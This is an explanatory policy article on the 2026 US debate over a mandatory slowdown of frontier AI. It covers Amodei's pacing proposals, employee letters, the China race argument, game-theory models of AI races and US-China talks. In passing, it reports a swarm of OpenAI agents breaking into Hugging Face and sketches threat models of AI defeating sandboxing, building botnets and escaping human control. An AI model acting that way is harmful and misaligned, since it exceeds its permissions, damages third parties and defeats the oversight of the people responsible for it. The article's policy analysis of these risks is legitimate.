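# Why the US government opposes a mandatory slowdown of AI development

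## What was proposed, and what the government refused

A mandatory slowdown of AI development would legally require every company at the forefront of the technology to delay, limit or stop its work on more capable systems. The United States has no such law. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, and more than a thousand of their employees, asked for ways to slow development, and President Donald Trump's administration refused to order a slowdown. But people used the word "slowdown" for several quite different requests, and the administration did not refuse all of them.

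The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Developers train a model by using software to adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, until it does well on huge quantities of text and then on practical tasks. The first and broadest stage of training is called pretraining. Training and running a model both take compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Access to these chips is the most important ingredient in developing AI, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the contest with China. American companies develop the best chips, and the US government limits China's supply through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or services abroad.

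Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the range of forms it can take in a November 2026 essay, which Lifland quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). At the mundane end, AI companies have for years had models write code for filtering data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervening in the process or understanding it. No model can do this yet, but Amodei thinks one may be able to soon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The year's proposals stem from the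 fear that new generations of AI will arrive faster than people can test and correct them.

### Four ways to slow down

A single company can choose to slow down without anyone's permission, but it bears all the losses, and its rivals can use the time to catch up.

Companies can also slow down together, which spreads the burden, but antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Anthropic has stated that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes that statement and describes a coordinated pause as the sharpest case of how uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety. The usual proposed remedy is an antitrust waiver, which is government permission for competitors to coordinate in ways the law might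 otherwise forbid.

The 2026 proposals mostly aim for a legal limit on the pace of frontier AI development. They call this "pacing", which means slowing development enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping it. Because the limit would bind every frontier developer at once, companies would not have to trust each other. But someone would have to write the law and check compliance, and an American law would not bind a Chinese lab.

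A moratorium goes further, completely halting some kind of AI development for a set time or until conditions are met. Amodei rejects one, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI development may unfold, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time for a deal with China. He still supports much of the legislation that Amodei proposes, including mandatory testing and outside evaluators inside the companies. They disagree mainly about the pause and about whether the risks can become very small without a deal with China.

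### The employees' letter

The year's first large appeal came on July 28, 2026, when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled Pacing the Frontier (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the list from that day, posted online, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement.

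Employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) includes the full text. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They wanted a slowdown to be possible but did not yet ask for one.

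Andrew Trask, whose tally Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the signatories' names with staff counts on LinkedIn and found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. The share was much higher among the best-known researchers. The signatories did not all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary and wanted a plan in case it was. The letter is good evidence that many insiders expect to need a way to slow development, but weak evidence of how many would slow it now.

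### The September essay

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). It also described political institutions as very slow to act.

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct, and gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for that outcome within ten years. This account comes from *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a blog post by Trent (2026), who regards such warnings as Anthropic's marketing.

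Days later, on September 12, Amodei published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly, he writes, because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

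He also says he saw little value in earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much. Researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can now see how things go wrong in current models, and that if slowing down gained even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

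His plan has three steps, which Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, summarises in detail:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside safety teams such as METR get desks, badges and laptops inside each frontier company, with access to training processes as well as finished models. They may publish their findings without the company's editorial control, apart from redactions on a few grounds such as security. Amodei's precedent is the bank supervisor who works on site. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
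2. **Coordination among democracies.** Regulation covers every US frontier company, so that none loses ground by being careful. Companies also agree on voluntary standards, with government mediation and a narrow antitrust waiver. Amodei prefers "checkpoints" tied to what a model can do: one that can defeat common sandboxing, the isolation that keeps a program away from other systems, would need certified alignment properties before release. He thinks companies could more easily game a limit on training compute.
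3. **Talks with authoritarian governments, above all China's.** Amodei ranks four possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible. A global body for testing models before release would be hard to give any teeth. He puts a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped US and Soviet nuclear missiles, just on the edge of possible, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

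Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as far as the US lead over authoritarian countries allows, so his plan combines pacing with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He disagrees with the White House less than the September quarrel suggested. He accepts that China matters, but thinks the US lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety.

Support came within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that Saturday, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was the prominent dissenter.

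The companies' public agreement carried a legal risk. Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four consumers sued all three companies and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, not leaked documents, and treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. The filing does not settle the legal question, but it shows why Amodei had asked for government protection.

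### The November essay

On November 30 Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
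3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A waiting period applies before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one.
5. Thresholds for capability stop the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

Amodei wants such a law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

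The newest element is the waiting period, which Amodei suggests setting at 60 to 90 days at first, with a qualified agency free to lengthen it substantially. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day period during which it will not use a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff may use the model. The Straits Times linked the gap between the two figures to pressure from investors and competitors; Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff from capability research to safety and security. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to drop them.

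On the estimates so far, a waiting period would gain less time than the "year or two" of the September essay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because a company continues its research with its best deployed model, which is only slightly worse than the one it is holding back. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland considers these figures highly uncertain, and they are not independent of Gould and Bostock's, since both come from the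 same group's modelling.

Lifland's median estimate, probably a slight underestimate, is that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay may therefore set a company back considerably against its rivals while doing very little to slow the technology.

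### The refusal

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Biden administration did not order a pause. It obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies that July, and in October President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

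Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025 and told his agencies to plan how to keep America dominant in AI. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes what followed. Six months after the revocation, America's AI Action Plan set out how to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. That same month, however, the administration used export control law to temporarily ban two of Anthropic's models, so it did not oppose every kind of intervention.

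David Sacks, Michael Kratsios and Scott Bessent have made the administration's case. Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and shaped much of its AI policy. He had left that post by the time of the September dispute, and Fortune (2026) called him the former czar in August. Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Bessent is the Treasury secretary.

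Sacks answered Amodei on September 13 as a private citizen. He suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape rules to protect themselves from rivals. But he supported any company that chose to slow down because its unreleased models were frightening, and told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". On September 14, Trump called the executives' warnings a hoax in a live phone call with Huang at a conference in Los Angeles. He also wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

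On September 29 Trump gathered technology executives at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as the companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. So the administration did not object to outside checks that companies accept voluntarily, but it would not impose a slowdown on all of them by law. The first reason Trump gave was China.

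## The argument from the race with China

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). He said guardrails were possible but named none, and he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. He also suggested that winning would help to address the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). Later that month, Trump received Xi Jinping, China's president, at the White House, and they agreed to alert each other to AI incidents. But Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership (*US-China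 AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

A slogan is hard to test. Written out in full, the argument behind it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The US lead over China is short.
2. The country that wins gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. A US mandate would bind only US companies.
4. China would not slow down in step.
5. Therefore a mandatory slowdown would forfeit the advantage to China.

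### Who asserts what

No official has set the argument out in this form. The pieces come from different people.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that the US lead over China is short. In June, after leaving office, Sacks put it at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could erase it, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). The administration's opponents give similar figures. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told a Harvard forum in October that the lead was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Amodei's range of six to twelve months overlaps with both estimates.

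The claim that winning brings a lasting advantage comes mainly from Bessent. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter," and that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In these remarks he does not explain what the winner would gain or why the loser could not catch up later.

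The third premise holds as a matter of jurisdiction, because Congress cannot order a Chinese lab to wait. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, describes the same problem for companies and countries, each of which can slow itself but not its rivals. However, American policy already affects Chinese labs indirectly, through the supply of chips and access to American models. A law could therefore slow companies at home while the government tightened restrictions on China's access to both, a combination Amodei proposes.

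Officials mostly assume the fourth premise. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that rushed regulation could hand China an advantage, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. His warning makes sense only if China keeps going. But Bessent said in June that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", in remarks that Senator Banks's office (2026) published. So he thinks American strength can change what China does, though that doesn't mean it could bring about a Chinese slowdown.

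Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the US would lose its lead only if the slowdown lasted long enough for China to catch up.

### How quickly a waiting period would use up the lead

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that US developers produce two generations of frontier models a year and that each must wait 60 to 90 days, the range Amodei suggested for his waiting period. Suppose also that every day of waiting is a day of lost progress, and that Chinese labs keep up their present pace. The United States then loses 120 to 180 days a year, or about four to six months. Starting from Sacks's estimate, the lead would last this long:

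| Lead at the start | With 60-day waits | With 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 27 months | 18 months |

On these assumptions, a mandatory slowdown would end the US lead over China in one to just over two years. If the law took effect in early 2027, China would catch up by the spring of 2029 at the latest, so the race argument looks strong.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that every day of waiting is a lost day. Research would continue with the previous AI model, so Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 126 days in total, not 120 days every year. If Chinese labs gained all of those 126 days, a six-month lead would shrink to about two months and a nine-month lead to about five. The United States would still be ahead, though only narrowly in the first case, and the estimate comes from a single model of AI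 progress.

Copying also affects how dangerous a slowdown would be. Washington accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one AI on another's outputs. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation in July, and he repeated the accusation before Congress in September (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). Copying helps a follower catch up faster, which could make a slowdown more dangerous, but a follower that depends on copying has less to copy once the leader stops.

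The economist Li Gan built this effect into a model of two countries. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's progress each month has two parts:

*follower's progress = its own research + 0.11 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)*

The second part of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and it shrinks as the gap closes. In Gan's calibration, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, rather than the six months that simple subtraction would give.

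Gan took the 12-month assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the follower's equation to it. The model is more informative about what would shorten the time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. If both countries halted development for two years but kept adding compute, the follower could then catch up in less than six months by breaking the agreement.

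Greater compute could also widen the US lead before a slowdown reduces it. Bessent said in April that the US share of the world's computing power was in the 50s and might reach "70 or 80%" in a few years (Miami Herald, 2026). In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If, again only for illustration, the lead would otherwise grow by three months a year, the waiting periods would shrink it by a net one to three months a year, and a six-month lead would last between two years and more than six.

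The administration has itself accepted a short delay for the sake of security. Earlier in 2026 officials held up the release of the latest American models for several weeks because they feared that hackers would get hold of them, according to The Nightly's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*. The delay did not apply to development, so it probably reduced the American lead less than a waiting period on research would. The arithmetic is a much stronger argument against a long slowdown by one country than against a short one.

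### Whether winning would last

In ordinary software, a competitor's next product can erase a six-month lead. "Whoever wins AI wins" is true only if something can make such a short lead permanent, and the best candidate is recursive self-improvement.

Gan's model shows how this could happen. It covers the period from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three, because by the end the AI makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. By Gan's equations, ignoring any copying, a rival on the same path but six months behind will have made only about 30 percent of the gain when the leader finishes. The gap in capability grows much larger even though the rival is still six months behind.

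But the rival is still only six months from finishing. The leader's advantage becomes permanent only if it can use those months to stop the rival from finishing. Otherwise, the rival gains the same abilities half a year later. The premise therefore requires that research accelerate sharply and that the leader be able and willing to use a temporary superiority to hold the other country down. Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" assumes both conditions without arguing for them.

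The acceleration of research that would make winning the race decisive is also what Amodei fears. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of development. An official can consistently believe that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful and remain controllable, but would have to defend that belief separately, because a quick victory over China would not show that it is true.

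If self-improvement turns out to be slow, a head start may still help without deciding who wins. Gan's companion paper on competition between companies, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), represents the advantage of arriving early with a number. It ranges from zero, where the commercial prize is a lottery, to very high values, where the first to arrive takes everything. At the value Gan uses, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55 percent of the time, instead of a third. With only two labs, otherwise equal, a six-month head start gives the leader a 61 percent chance of winning.

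That is worth having, but it is far from winning everything. Gan also chose the value, rather than measuring it, so that the labs in the model would race as fast as the scenario assumes, and applying it to countries instead of companies is a stretch. The model is more useful for showing how the risk changes with that value. The scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at racing speed. When Gan halves the importance of a head start, the labs slow down and the chance falls to 49 percent, and when Gan doubles it, they speed up and the chance rises to 81 percent. The closer "whoever wins AI wins" is to being true, the more dangerous the race becomes, and the more everyone in it would gain from a common limit.

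The two countries also probably have different goals. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services, not to develop artificial general intelligence. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) similarly argues that the race framework oversimplifies two quite different strategies. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest that countries win through wide adoption and constant iteration rather than one breakthrough model (*Two Loops*, 2026). In a contest like that, a few months' delay at the frontier would lose the United States only some customers and influence.

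China could change its official goals, and a dramatic American success would give it good reason to. So this evidence weakens the premise but doesn't refute it.

The claim that the American lead is short is also in tension with the claim that victory would last. If Chinese labs reproduce each American advance within months, victory would last only if they at some point became unable to do so. The race argument is incomplete without an explanation of when and why that would happen. Recursive self-improvement may be the explanation, but Trump and Bessent have asserted that victory would last without making that argument.

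### What racing does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known formal treatment of an AI race. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

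A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* equal teams. Teams keep reducing safety until the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*). Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams increases.

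When every team knows every team's capability, the leader can choose its safety level based on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to set its own safety at *s* − Δ. This isn't worthwhile if *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the second team's payoff from letting the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

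Setting µ to 1 in the paper's formulas gives these average chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The model can indicate the direction of each effect in the real world, but not its size. Bessent said that there is no day after tomorrow if China wins, which implies an enmity close to 1, meaning that a Chinese victory would be about as bad as a catastrophe. In this model, a government that acted on that view would accept less safety for the same lead.

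Surprisingly, knowing about a rival's progress makes the outcome worse, because a team can tell when the rival is close enough to make a risk worth taking. But the teams choose only once, so they cannot watch each other and respond, as governments do over years.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows with the distance by which the more advanced company has outrun it. Three outcomes are possible, depending on how high the danger is:

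- **Low danger.** The companies cannot sustain a permanent slowdown, because either would do better by racing.
- **Middling danger.** Racing and slowing down are both stable. Both companies prefer to slow, but neither can bring this about alone. In one worked example, a leader that slows against a rival that never will earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races.
- **High danger.** Permanent racing is no longer stable. A leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races, because the disaster it avoids matters more than the ground it loses.

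Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximising companies and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China. If the results do apply, the race argument holds when the technology's danger is low or moderate but fails when it is high. How much it matters that China would not slow down alongside the United States then depends on how dangerous the technology is, which the race argument cannot establish.

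Their result on information is also the opposite of the 2013 paper's. If companies can hide what their internal models can do until release, a slowdown is harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rivals react. Their result seems the better guide to a contest between governments, which can respond to what they see.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the logic of the race argument. According to the paper, supporters of racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. This takes the other side's choice as given, but the paper argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A government that speeds up because it believes China will not slow down may therefore help make that belief true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would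 encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

There is a little behavioural evidence that competitors take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a racing game in which unsafe development was faster. They took their opponent's previous choices into account, and they were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Volunteers in a game are a poor guide to how a government or a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would behave. If the result does apply to them, keeping China behind may tempt Chinese labs to take risks, and the United States would face the same temptation if it lost its lead.

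### The lead as a reason to slow down

A lead over China can also be a reason to slow down, because a country six months ahead can give up some of that time and remain in front. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety rises in direct proportion to its lead. Amodei's plan rests on the same idea. Sullivan accepted that the race was close but cautioned that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, observes that the September call for a slowdown came from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which build most of the American models in the race. They made the call even though they have the most to lose commercially from a Chinese victory.

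On this reading, a lead over China improves safety only if the country uses it to slow down. If American companies stay six months ahead until they reach the most dangerous systems and then build those at full speed, the lead makes no difference to the risk of losing control of AI.

The administration's best answer starts from a point Bessent has made more than once. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and gave it as the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails. If the lead makes China willing to negotiate, the United States should trade it for Chinese restraint rather than give it away. A slowdown that binds both countries would reduce the risk everywhere, including the Chinese share that a slowdown of American companies alone would leave untouched.

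Gan's work strengthens this answer beyond what officials have argued. Even if the leader slows without losing its lead, the follower would later need less time to catch up. In the calibration, two kinds of domestic rule reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. The first is a monthly ceiling on risk. The second is a lag on the models that a company may use for research, which closely resembles Amodei's waiting period. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most capable and the follower can catch up.

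*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes another drawback of delay. Some of the danger comes from each step to a more capable model, and some from every month in which people use a dangerous model that already exists. Slowing down adds more of those months, so it reduces the total danger only if safety researchers learn enough in the meantime. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

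This is a serious case against a badly designed waiting period, but it is an awkward one for the Trump administration to make. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, while Trump holds that the dangers will not happen. A domestic rule can greatly increase global risk only if the danger is large, and in that case racing ahead without an agreement is also hard to defend. If the danger is small, the argument is mainly about commercial and military rivalry. The lead is also useful as a bargaining chip for only a limited time, because it is worth something to China only while the United States is willing to trade it. In the same model, restricting the follower's own research, or what it learns from the leader, lengthens the time it needs to catch up, and a government can do either without deciding how fast its own companies should go.

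## Whether China could be brought into a slowdown

The United States and China held talks on AI throughout 2026. They agreed to set up a forum and to warn each other of serious incidents, and they reached an understanding about military use. No public account of the talks mentions a limit on how fast either country develops AI. US officials assume that China would not join a slowdown, but this is a prediction, because Washington has not publicly proposed one to Beijing.

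### What Washington has said and done

American officials treat global rules and talks with Beijing separately. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The day before, Trump had proposed to the General Assembly an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. So the administration was objecting to an international authority over AI, not to every international arrangement that involves AI.

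A year later the position had hardly changed. In September 2026, as world leaders met at the UN, Gold wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) that the White House and its allies were lonely in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. Gold noted that even Xi differed from Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In November Trump again opposed global regulation, this time at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

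The talks with Beijing began with a narrower concern, keeping "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. At a summit there in May, the two delegations planned a protocol of best practices for this purpose, Lawder reported. On September 20 Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The two men also discussed rogue AI agents and the danger of terrorists or criminals using AI for cyber or biological attacks (Stan 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

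Trump and Xi adopted the proposal at their Washington summit later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has almost the same wording but calls the forum the "AI Dialogue". This discrepancy is harmless in a press release, but a treaty limiting "super intelligence" would need both texts to cover the same systems.

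Stan reports that in late September Trump also said he did not want an AI safety deal with China. Trump seems willing to exchange warnings but not to accept an obligation. On October 3, Bessent similarly said that the United States could not lose its lead to the Chinese, and his answer to executives who wanted regulation was "Well, then they should slow down."

In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit, that the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). Bessent expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems,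 a safeguard that Washington had left voluntary for its own developers.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than what Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work. The Chinese state news agency's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) says Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement.

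BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader result, but neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one lists any such guardrails. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He was probably right, because a country can keep a human in charge of every missile launch without slowing its training of new models.

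The warning channel is closer to what a slowdown would need, because it concerns the failures of AI systems themselves, but it is still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either government should do after an alert. So it is unclear whether Washington would have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. EconoTimes summarises an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

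### The Chinese position

Like Trump, the Chinese government rejected the call to slow down. On September 14, the day Trump called the executives' warnings a hoax, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI. He wanted countries to promote open and inclusive development instead.

Chinese policy combines fast adoption with state control. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of above 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must file their models with the internet regulator. These rules restrict what a service may show its users but do not limit the size of the models companies may train. An official safety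 framework from September 2025 does list loss of human control among the risks of AI.

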